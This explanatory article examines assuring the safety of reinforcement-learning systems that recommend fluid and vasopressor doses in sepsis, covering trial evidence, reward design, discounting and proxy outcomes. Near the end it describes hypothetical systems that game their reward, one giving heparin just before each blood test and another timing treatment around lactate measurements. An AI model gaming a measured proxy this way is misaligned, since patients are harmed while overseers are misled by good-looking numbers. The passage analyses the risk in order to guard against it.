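# Assuring the safety of machine learning for treatment decisions that have no fixed specification

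## What makes a clinical problem ill-defined?

Machine-learning systems work from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. Some read medical scans, some warn that a patient may be getting worse, and a few research systems recommend treatment. Anyone who wants to use such a system on patients must show that it is acceptably safe. The usual way to do this starts with a specification, an explicit statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check the system against. For some clinical tasks, nobody can write one. Doctors perform these tasks every day, often well, but they cannot say in general what the right decision is, or they disagree about it.

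A clinical problem is ill-defined when experts cannot state, or do not agree on, what counts as the right decision. An ordinary diagnostic question, such as whether a bone is fractured, does have a right answer. Radiologists may get it wrong or disagree, but a CT scan or another X-ray two weeks later will usually show whether the bone is fractured. A developer can therefore collect images, label them with the correct answers and count a system's errors.

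No scan can show how much fluid, and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure, a patient with sepsis should receive in the next four hours. Two weeks later, doctors will know how the patient did on the dose they got, but not whether it was the best one, because a patient can die on the best available dose or recover on a poor one.

### Sepsis and its two treatments

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The current definition, Sepsis-3 (2016), is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Researchers usually apply it by looking for a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. Septic shock is the severe form, in which the circulation fails. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the newest international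 guideline, estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year.

Even the definition of sepsis is contested. Some physicians object that a patient must already have a failing organ to qualify, which is late to start treatment. But Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, remark that almost every hospital patient risked being labelled septic under earlier, wider definitions. Prescott and colleagues adopt Sepsis-3 but tell clinicians to diagnose by overall clinical assessment, and they grade the diagnosis as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. The label also covers very different patients. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give a hospital mortality of over 40% for septic shock. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial in patients whom they describe as meeting the Sepsis-3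 criteria for septic shock, and about 11% died in hospital. The trial left out some of the sickest patients, which probably explains part of the difference, though hardly all of it.

Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and the failing circulation mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions called crystalloids, fill the blood vessels so that the heart has more to pump. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, chiefly by narrowing the vessels. Since either treatment will raise the pressure, a doctor who sees a low reading can choose between them.

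Fluids and vasopressors can each do harm when a patient gets too little or too much. Too little fluid leaves organs short of blood, while too much can flood the lungs, prolong the time on a ventilator, worsen kidney injury and even kill. The 2026 review *Fluids in sepsis* describes FEAST, a trial in over 3,000 severely ill children with fever, in which about 10.5% of those who received rapid doses of fluid died within 48 hours, against 7.3% of those who did not. Unexpectedly, the extra deaths came from collapse of the circulation, which the fluid was meant to treat. Too little vasopressor leaves blood pressure low for longer, which is associated with worse outcomes in observational studies. Too much exposes the patient needlessly to a powerful drug that may reduce blood flow to tissue, and in many hospitals the treatment takes up an intensive-care bed.

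### What guidelines and trials leave open

Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 millilitres of crystalloid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2.4 litres for a person of 80 kilograms and average height. The figure is based on observational studies, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. In one of these studies, which covered 612 American hospitals, patients who received a moderate volume died less often than patients who received very little or very much. This could mean that a moderate dose is best, but the same pattern would appear if doctors gave unusual amounts to unusually sick people. The second explanation is an example of confounding, which is distortion that arises when a factor that the study did not record or adjust for influences both the treatment and the outcome.

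A European panel, Mekontso Dessap, AlShamsi and colleagues (2025), looked at the same question a year earlier and suggested up to 30 millilitres per kilogram, the amount that Prescott and colleagues treat as a minimum. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and defend their minimum by arguing that harm generally appears at far larger volumes, above about 50 millilitres per kilogram. They interpret a Zambian trial as an example of such harm. Adults on an aggressive protocol there received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours and 48.1% of them died, compared with 33% of those on usual care, who received 2 litres. By the panel's estimate of body weights, the protocol came to at least 70 millilitres per kilogram. Their interpretation is fair, but usual care in the same trial came to about 50, so the result is little help to doctors in the range where the two panels disagree.

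If a patient's circulation is still failing after the first 30 millilitres per kilogram of fluid, Prescott and colleagues suggest in their guideline either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. They pooled four randomised trials with 3,320 patients and found a risk ratio for death of 1.00 between the two approaches, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.10. They also suggest giving fluid first and starting vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, but the evidence for this is of very low certainty, and they call the timing a matter of debate.

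They also listed five trials then under way that might settle the timing. Peake and colleagues reported one of them, ARISE FLUIDS, in June 2026. They randomly assigned 1,000 adults with early septic shock, at 51 hospitals, to receive either little further fluid and immediate vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Over the first day, the early-vasopressor group received a median of 1.1 litres less fluid. Both groups had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital by day 90, the main outcome. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%), although the investigators acknowledge that biased reporting may account for part of this difference.

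Whether this study settles the question depends on how the question is defined. In the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's statement *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, Peter Jones, who led the study in New Zealand, concludes that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient. An emergency physician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objected that the fluids group had not received the 30 millilitres per kilogram that the US Medicare agency expects. According to the published medians, patients had received about 18 millilitres per kilogram before randomisation, a little over two hours after arrival, and the fluids group received about 10 more in the next hour. Medians do not add exactly, but these suggest a total of roughly 28 at the three-hour mark, against 20 in the other group. The objection is therefore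 correct, but the shortfall is small and doesn't undermine the comparison much.

The results on deaths are a bigger reason for caution. By day 90, 16.4% of the early-vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.85 to 1.54, so early vasopressors might cut deaths by 15% or raise them by 54%. According to DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, a tracker of trial registrations, another of the five trials, EVIS, was still recruiting, and its target had been cut from 3,286 patients to about 1,000. A trial of that size may well leave similar uncertainty about deaths.

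Researchers define "early" vasopressor treatment for septic shock in different ways. The studies in the 2026 systematic review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* variously define it as starting within one, two or three hours, or before the patient reaches hospital. Three of them use one hour but measure it from different events: the recognition of sepsis, the onset of shock or the first dose of fluid. A developer who wanted to write "start vasopressors early" into a specification would have to choose a starting point, because researchers have not agreed on one.

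The guideline's own panel advises against treating most of it as a fixed specification. Prescott and colleagues call suggestions like those quoted here conditional recommendations, and they warn that these are less suitable for rigid performance measures because the right course varies with the patient's values, the circumstances and the available resources.

### Why better trials would not be enough

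Lack of consensus is the most visible reason clinical problems are ill-defined, and the one that research can most plausibly reduce. Three other reasons would remain even if the next trials were large and their results clear.

The outcomes people care about can conflict. They want a treatment to keep the patient alive, but they also care about later disability, pain, and whether the patient wanted the treatment. Many survivors of sepsis are left with new physical, cognitive or mental health problems. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2026 *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend discussing the goals of care with the patient or family, preferably within 72 hours. Some patients will accept a long stay in intensive care for a small chance of survival, and others will not. The right dose can therefore differ between two patients with identical blood tests.

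Choosing a single measure of success means settling such conflicts, usually in a line of the methods section. In ARISE FLUIDS, patients scored 0 days alive and out of hospital if they died at any time before day 90, even after two months at home, or if they survived but spent all 90 days in hospital. Peake and colleagues found that scoring death as −1 did not change the result. But the scoring is still a judgement about what matters, and more data of the same kind cannot show that it is the correct one. In the same trial, early vasopressors did better on fluid in the lungs but worse on intensive-care admissions (76.5% against 67.8%), and their effect on deaths was uncertain, so someone has to decide how much each outcome counts.

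Another difficulty is the counterfactual, the outcome a patient would have had under the treatment they did not get. Let $Y(a)$ be a patient's outcome under treatment $a$. The benefit of early over late vasopressors for that patient is $Y(\text{early}) - Y(\text{late})$, but nobody can observe both terms because each patient goes through the episode only once. A randomised trial instead estimates the average benefit by comparing two similar groups. An average of zero could mean that the choice makes no difference to anyone, or that, among 1,000 patients, early vasopressors save 50 who would otherwise have died and kill 50 others who would have lived. In the second case, advice that either strategy is acceptable would be correct on average but seriously wrong for those 100 patients.

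Personalised treatment rests on the hope that groups of patients respond differently and that a computer can tell them apart. *The evolution of sepsis care*, a 2026 review, argues that uniform protocols reach their limits after the acute phase because patients with sepsis differ so much. ARISE FLUIDS gives this hope little direct support, because the effect of early vasopressors did not appear to differ meaningfully by age, sex, lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), severity of illness, source of infection or earlier fluid. But these analyses split patients by one factor at a time, and the intervals are wide. For patients with higher lactate, the interval runs from about seven days worse with early vasopressors to nearly two days better.

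Repeated decisions make the problem harder. If a doctor chooses one of five dose levels for fluid and one of five for vasopressor every four hours, there are 25 options each time and $25^6$, or about 244 million, possible courses of treatment in a day. Each patient follows one of them, and no trial could compare more than a handful.

Much of what a good clinician knows never enters the record. Burton and colleagues point out that clinical decisions combine the patient's history, the physical examination and the recorded numbers, but a system reading the electronic record gets only the numbers. Habli and colleagues give an example from fluid treatment. Patients lose water through their skin and breath, and nobody can log this loss electronically. A system that works from the logged figures might recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.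 A doctor may also disregard a wildly abnormal blood result, suspecting that someone mishandled the sample, without recording the decision.

The guideline depends on the same unrecorded knowledge. Prescott and colleagues allow doctors to start fluids and vasopressors together in unstable shock, and say that doctors should identify unstable shock by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin and an ashen look. In the fluids group of ARISE FLUIDS, one trigger for vasopressors was the doctor's judgement that the patient had received enough fluid. Better recording would help capture some of this knowledge. Interviewing doctors helps less than one might expect because, as Burton and colleagues caution, clinicians may rationalise their decisions after the fact.

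### The terms of safety engineering

Safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent. A hazard is a situation that can lead to patient harm if it is not controlled, such as a patient with fluid overload being about to receive another litre. A safety requirement is a checkable condition that a system must meet to control a hazard, such as a cap on the fluid it may recommend in any four-hour period. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls are in place. A safety case brings these together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

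Habli and colleagues observe that critical medical software has so far had tightly defined functions. For example, the specification for an infusion pump can require that a pump set to 100 millilitres an hour deliver that rate within a stated tolerance, which an engineer can test on a bench. The doctor decides whether that rate is right for the patient. A system that recommends the rate takes over part of this decision, which the specification does not cover. The difference between what people want from a system and what they have managed to specify is the specification gap, which Burton and colleagues call the semantic gap.

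A cap on fluid can be checked and may prevent deaths, but it does not specify which dose below the cap is best.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Developers who cannot specify the right dose can still try to have a computer search for it. Reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. The AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, uses this method to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis.

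The state $s$ is the system's description of the patient at one moment, built from recorded measurements such as blood pressure and lactate. The action $a$ is what the system can choose, here a pair of doses for the next few hours. The reward $r$ is a number that follows each step or arrives at the end, perhaps a positive one if the patient survives and a negative one if not. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps a patient's recorded state to a treatment, so that $\pi(s) = a$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

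$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

No one needs to know the right dose to use this scheme, but the developers must define the reward, which expresses their judgment of which outcomes matter and by how much. They must also define the state, which omits anything that was not recorded. If the number the system is trained to optimize differs from what clinicians want to know or achieve (known as target specification bias), more training will not correct the mismatch.

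### Underspecification is a different problem

Machine learning has a similar term, "underspecification", with a different meaning. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) use it to mean that the data and tests do not determine a single model, so many models pass the tests but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes what happens when developers train the same kind of model several times on the same data and vary only an arbitrary detail, such as the random numbers that start the training. In one experiment, models that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina scored about equally well on ordinary test images but diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

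The doctors in that example know what a correct grade is. The developer's tests failed to separate the good models from the fragile ones, and harsher tests, with images from more cameras, would do better. A specification gap can exist with only one model, even if that model does exactly what its reward function rewards, and more tests do not help until somebody decides what counts as passing.

A sepsis system can have both problems. Two policies might tie on estimated survival but recommend different doses for the same patient. When two models give different answers about a retina, a specialist can look at the eye and say which is right, but specialists may disagree about which sepsis policy is right.

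## How does a learning system turn "treat the patient well" into a number?

Reinforcement learning requires a developer to define a state, a set of actions and a reward, none of which is predefined for sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defined all three for their system, the AI Clinician, and many later systems copy large parts of their design. They developed it on 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at one teaching hospital in Boston. They estimated its performance from past records, and critics have disputed the estimate.

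### States and doses

The researchers took up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of each patient's sepsis and divided them into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and treatment. A clustering program then sorted steps with similar values into 750 groups, and each group became a state.

The system gives the same advice to every patient in a state. Burton and colleagues describe the method as memoryless because it considers a patient's current state but not how the patient reached it. A patient whose blood pressure is recovering can therefore share a state with one whose pressure is falling, although a doctor might treat them differently. The 48 variables also leave out the bedside examination and the fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath.

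Finer states would need more data. The 750 states and 25 possible treatments make 18,750 combinations. The 13,666 training admissions supply roughly 200,000 steps, or about ten per combination, and many combinations have far fewer because doctors mostly use a few common treatments. Splitting every state into improving and deteriorating patients would halve that average.

Each of the 25 treatments combines the total fluid given over four hours with the highest vasopressor dose in that time. Both have five levels, zero and four bands based on past doses. The fluid bands are up to 50 millilitres, 50 to 180, 180 to 530, and above 530. The system therefore counts 600 millilitres as the same action as the international guideline's 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram patient, so even with perfect estimates it could not settle the disagreement between the two guideline panels.

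Burton and colleagues presume that the bedside nurse would choose the exact dose within a band, with advice from doctors. They also point out that doctors tend to keep a patient's treatment fairly steady, which may be good. The AI Clinician chooses afresh every four hours and has no such tendency.

The developers limited how far the system could depart from normal practice by allowing only treatments that doctors had chosen relatively often, as Komorowski and colleagues explain in a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors had chosen the recommended pair more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states and less often in the other 237, although an even split among the 25 options would give each one only 4%.

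### From a reward to a value for every dose

The AI Clinician's reward arrives at the end of the record. It is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. To choose a dose on the first day, the system needs to know how each option affects the chance of getting that reward later. It calculates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

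$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, which is zero until the end. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the patient will be in state $s'$ four hours later, which the developers estimate by counting what happened in the records. The last term is the value of the best action available in that next state, discounted by $\gamma$.

Suppose 70% of patients given dose A in some state moved to a state worth 80 points and 30% moved to one worth 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dose A has a value of $0.99 \times (0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20)$, or about 61. If dose B led to the same two states equally often, its value would be 49.5, and the system would recommend A. The AI Clinician repeats this calculation for all its states, updating the policy until no change of dose would raise any state's value.

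The arithmetic is sound if the counts reflect what the doses do. But if doctors gave B mainly to patients who looked worse in ways no one recorded, the formula would not correct for this confounding.

### Survival as the only reward

Without discounting, a patient with a survival probability of $p$ has an expected reward of $100p - 100(1-p)$, or $200p - 100$, so an 80% chance of survival gives an expected reward of 60. The scheme is easy to understand and does not depend on which blood tests are chosen. However, it gives the full penalty to a patient who dies on day 89 and the full reward to one who dies on day 91, and it scores a survivor on permanent dialysis the same as one who goes home well.

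Komorowski and colleagues defend the 90-day reward by arguing that longer-term survival is what matters to patients. They cite trials in which treatment aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could worsen survival, and say experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses survival to discharge from intensive care for its own survival-only comparison. It argues that a system should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If a patient dies 60 days after discharge, a system trained on 90-day survival might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Both measures are reasonable, because longer follow-up catches harm that appears late but also counts deaths that no dose in the first three days could have prevented.

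A reward for survival alone gives the learner very little information. A 72-hour record with a decision every four hours contains 18 decisions and one result, so the learner must compare thousands of patients to work out which decisions mattered. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way.

### Adding blood tests and severity scores

One common reward combines survival with the SOFA score and lactate. Later researchers trace it to work including Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, give a version of the step-by-step part:

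$$r_t = c_0 \tanh(n_t) + c_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) + c_2 \tanh(L_{t+1} - L_t)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of organ systems with a SOFA score above zero and $L_t$ is the lactate level. The coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how heavily the reward penalises organ failure, a rising SOFA score and rising lactate. Because tanh flattens out, large changes in lactate affect the reward little more than moderate ones. A separate reward for survival or death comes at the end.

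Tan and colleagues also test a reward that, at every step, subtracts the patient's NEWS2 early-warning score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. NEWS2 adds up abnormalities in vital signs such as heart rate and breathing.

An invented example shows what the coefficients do. Treatment F gives 80% survival and lowers lactate by 1 unit. Treatment V gives 78% survival and lowers lactate by 2 units. With +15 for survival and −15 for death, the expected rewards are:

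$$F: 0.80 \times 15 - 0.20 \times 15 = 9.0$$

$$V: 0.78 \times 15 - 0.22 \times 15 = 8.4$$

F scores higher than V before lactate is counted. Adding 1 point for each unit by which lactate falls raises F to 10.0 and V to 10.4, which puts V ahead even though it would lead to 20 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

With a lactate weight of $w$, F scores $9.0 + w$ and V scores $8.4 + 2w$, so V scores higher when $w$ exceeds 0.6. There is no clinical consensus on whether the weight should be above or below 0.6, but the developer has to choose a value. That value sets an exchange rate between lactate and survival. Moving from certain death to certain survival is worth 30 points, so a weight of 0.6 makes one unit of lactate worth two percentage points of survival.

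The exchange rate also depends on the size of the survival reward. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the gap between F and V is 4 points instead of 0.6, and the system chooses F unless the lactate weight exceeds 4. Changing the scale from 15 to 100 makes no difference when survival is the only reward, but it can change the choice of treatment once lactate has a weight. Xu and colleagues use both scales in different comparisons in the same paper, and they complain that developers usually choose such weights without systematic justification.

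The shape of the function also matters. If the lactate reward uses tanh, as in the formula above, a fall of 2 units earns only slightly more than a fall of 1 (0.96 compared with 0.76). On the 15-point scale, the weight at which V overtakes F then rises from 0.6 to about 3.

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which treatment is best. Xu and colleagues describe a theorem on potential-based reward shaping. The developer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$, which might be higher when lactate is lower, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole stay, the intermediate scores cancel:

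$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a score of zero, all treatments for a given patient gain or lose the same amount. F would still rank above V, and the learner would still get feedback at every step. The theorem preserves whatever ranking the original reward gives, so it helps only a developer who is satisfied that survival alone is the right goal.

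### Inferring the reward from doctors

Developers can also try to learn the weights from what doctors do, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied it to 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III. Their reward is a weighted sum of changes in indicators such as SOFA, blood pressure and lactate. They warn that the usual indicators reflect the best known practice, which may be far from optimal, and that patients who improve in the short term may still die. They therefore used a separate model to find the measurements most closely linked to death, which were blood oxygen and clotting time, and added them to the reward.

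Inferring weights spares the developer from choosing them, but assumes that doctors' choices reveal the right goal. Tan and colleagues object that classical inverse reinforcement learning treats doctors as nearly optimal, even though their expertise and local protocols vary. If doctors habitually give too much fluid, a reward that explains their behaviour well may favour the excess. Yu and Huang's added measurements may reduce this problem, but treatment should not necessarily try to change a measurement just because it predicts death.

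Tan and colleagues (April 2026) took the discharge summaries that doctors wrote for 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and used a large language model to rate each patient's course from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 mean that the patient died, and 3 to 5 mean survival with a poor, partial or good recovery. Three doctors also rated 150 of the summaries, and the model's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as the doctors' ratings agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.91 against 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

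The researchers then paired patients with different scores and trained a reward function to give the higher total to the patient with the better score. In the basic form of the method, the probability of preferring patient $i$ to patient $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of patient $i$'s rewards over all steps. Tan and colleagues adjusted this so that a larger difference in scores demands a larger difference in rewards.

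They trained policies on this reward and on three others: survival alone, SOFA with lactate, and NEWS2. For each patient in the test set, they measured how far the doctors' doses differed from each policy's recommendations and whether larger differences were associated with worse outcomes. For the policy based on summaries, a difference one standard deviation larger was associated with about 62% higher odds of death. The figure was about 65% for the policies based on survival alone and on SOFA with lactate, so the new reward had no advantage on deaths. It did better on recovery, where the same increase was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, the strongest association of any policy. The policies ranked the same way among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, but the effects were smaller.

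Tan and colleagues stress that these associations do not show that following the policy would help. Some of the advantage on recovery is expected, because the language model is instructed to consider organ support, which the summaries describe. The policy was also associated with lighter treatment, partly because of how they measured this. If a policy recommends low doses, the patients whose doctors departed furthest from it will tend to be those who received high doses.

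The five-point scale contains clinical judgements of its own. The method requires the same difference in reward between scores of 2 and 3 as between 4 and 5, so moving from a prolonged death to survival with severe disability counts as much as moving from a partial to a good recovery. Under the instructions, a move to hospice or comfort care also strongly favours a score of 3. A patient's choice to stop aggressive treatment would therefore usually count as a poor outcome, even if the care was exactly what the patient wanted.

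### medR and the case against rewarding survival

Xu and colleagues go further in their February 2026 paper and remove survival from the reward altogether. Their system, medR, uses a large language model to choose the important measurements and write the reward function as computer code. Clinicians check the choice of measurements. The reward for each step is the change in a health score, minus a cost for treatment:

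$$r_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t) - \lambda C(a_t)$$

$\Phi$ is higher when measurements are recent and close to normal, and it shrinks over time to discourage long stays. $C(a_t)$ is higher for heavier treatment, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The language model writes several versions of the reward, and the researchers select one by comparing each version's totals with patient outcomes, the age of the measurements and the efficiency of treatment. Survival therefore still influences their choice.

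They argue against rewarding survival alone mainly because it credits and blames the wrong decisions. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite the best care. They also argue that pursuing survival above all else can lead to harmful overtreatment.

The medR paper tests its method on three tasks: sepsis (7,501 patients), mechanical ventilation (2,168) and dialysis for kidney failure (857). In sepsis, the policy trained on survival alone scored −45.3. Training on SOFA alone gave −13.1, training on survival and intermediate rewards together gave −17.7, and the better version of medR gave −12.4. The doctors' own treatment scored −54.5. Among survivors, the policy trained on survival alone chose the same pair of doses as the doctors in 25.4% of steps, and medR did so in 27.7%.

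These results are weaker support than they appear. The scores come from another reward function, written by a different language model, and don't measure survival, so a policy trained only on survival may score badly because it was trained for a different goal. medR's lead over plain SOFA in sepsis is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the dialysis task, training on survival alone did about as well as medR (−34.9 against −34.7). Agreement with doctors' decisions for patients who survived is also an odd test, since Xu and colleagues argue that robust patients can survive poor treatment.

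The formula also does less to encourage early recovery than they claim. Apart from deductions for treatment, the total depends only on the first and last health scores, because the intermediate ones cancel. Stabilising a patient on the first day therefore adds no more to the total than stabilising them on the third, unless the earlier recovery also shortens the stay or reduces the treatment needed.

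### Time steps and discounting

The length of a time step determines which clinical questions a system can represent. The AI Clinician uses four-hour steps, so it cannot compare the competing one-, two- and three-hour definitions of early vasopressor treatment. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as a compromise between the available data and the need to follow sudden changes.

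Most later researchers kept the four-hour step. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, with a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death. In the more stable of their two training set-ups, policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, but the differences were small. When evaluated on four-hour data, the one-hour, two-hour and four-hour policies all had estimated values of about 94.9, against 94.1 for doctors. The other set-up produced a different pattern.

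Shorter steps can also change the balance between rewards. Over 72 hours, a reward that subtracts the NEWS2 score at every step subtracts it 18 times with four-hour steps and 72 times with one-hour steps. If the survival reward stays the same, vital signs count four times as much relative to survival.

Discounting has a similar effect. Sun and Tang used a discount of 0.99 per step in training. At the first decision, a survival reward due at 72 hours is worth about 84% of its full value with four-hour steps ($0.99^{17}$), but only 49% with one-hour steps ($0.99^{71}$). If the lactate in the earlier example falls during the first step and the survival reward comes at 72 hours, the weight at which V overtakes F drops from 0.6 to about 0.51 with four-hour steps and 0.29 with one-hour steps. A developer can avoid this difference by adjusting the discount to the step length. Sun and Tang report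 the same 0.99 for every length, which may account for some of the differences they found. They used no discount when evaluating the policies.

When death carries a penalty, discounting also rewards delaying it. With −100 for death and a discount of 0.99 per four-hour step, a death at the end of the first day scores about −95 and one at the end of the third day about −84. The two extra days add 11 points, as much as raising the chance of survival by more than five percentage points would add on the undiscounted scale. Some families would be grateful for those two days, while others would see them as prolonging the patient's suffering.

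## When does improving a proxy outcome harm the patient?

Developers build the rewards for sepsis systems from proxy outcomes, measurable quantities that stand in for patient benefit. Lactate and the SOFA score are obvious proxies. Survival at 90 days is also a proxy, because it leaves out the survivor's quality of life. People choose a proxy because it usually improves when the patient does. But a treatment can improve the proxy and harm the patient, and medicine has a well-documented case of this from long before anyone trained a computer to choose doses.

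### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which a ventricle contracts too early. In the standard account, given in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, doctors treated these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Drugs that suppressed the beats should therefore have prevented sudden deaths.

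The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning in patients who had had a heart attack within the previous two years. The investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. The proxy had therefore already improved in everyone who received a drug in the main comparison.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs should have prevented but which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators had stopped both drugs in 1989 and could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in the two groups,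 so a doctor who saw only the survivors would have noticed little wrong.

Misplaced faith in a proxy may be only part of the explanation, because Holman, whose analysis the article on sponsorship bias discusses, puts much of the blame on drug-company money. According to the 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors have also stretched the result to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. The trial provides evidence about two drugs in people with recent heart attacks.

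*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide. By week six, 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients still available for heart monitoring, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, and the investigators called the drug an effective anti-arrhythmic. But the patients who had died could not be monitored, and they may well have been the ones with the worst arrhythmias. A reward that subtracts a severity score at every time step has the same flaw if it includes no separate penalty for death, because a patient who dies early gets fewer deductions.

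### What a valid surrogate must satisfy

When researchers use a proxy as the main result of a trial, they call it a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a valid one. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must be associated with the true outcome. The hardest condition is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If $D$ is death, $M$ is the marker used as a surrogate and $Z$ is the treatment, this means

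$$P(D \mid M, Z) = P(D \mid M)$$

Among patients with the same marker level, the risk of death must be the same whichever treatment they received.

Doctors trusted extra heartbeats as a proxy because they were associated with death, but they failed this last condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 3% of patients without them. Doctors might expect a drug that removes the beats to halve deaths in the first group to 3%. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in another 5% of these patients, their death rate rises to about 8%. A trial that counts only extra beats would show an improvement without detecting the increase in deaths.

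Checking the last condition for a drug takes a trial large enough to measure deaths, and after that trial, researchers no longer need the surrogate for that drug. The surrogate saves time only on the next drug, which may do harm in a new way. In practice, regulators accept weaker evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have said that meta-analyses of clinical trials showing an association between the marker and clinical outcomes are the usual minimum for traditional approval.

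In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Wallach and colleagues looked for such meta-analyses on 37 markers that the FDA lists as possible main endpoints for trials in 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They found none for 22 of the markers, as reported in FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says*. Few of the meta-analyses they did find gave strong evidence, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*. A marker without a meta-analysis may still be good, but nobody has pooled the trials to check.

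Relying on a proxy is riskier in reinforcement learning than in a drug trial. A trial tests one treatment chosen in advance, while a learning system searches a huge number of treatment courses for whatever raises its reward. If some course improves the proxy without helping the patient, the search may well find it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that controls heparin, a drug that slows clotting, and earns its reward from a periodic blood test. The system might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test and leave clotting poorly controlled the rest of the time. The paper's other hypothetical example is an automatic ventilator that keeps a patient's oxygen up in the short term in a way that damages the lungs in the long term. Doctors also measure lactate at intervals, so a system rewarded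 for lowering it could learn to time treatment around the tests too.

### Cost as a measure of illness

Unlike extra heartbeats, which occur in the patient's heart, some proxies depend as much on how the health system treats the patient as on the patient's condition.

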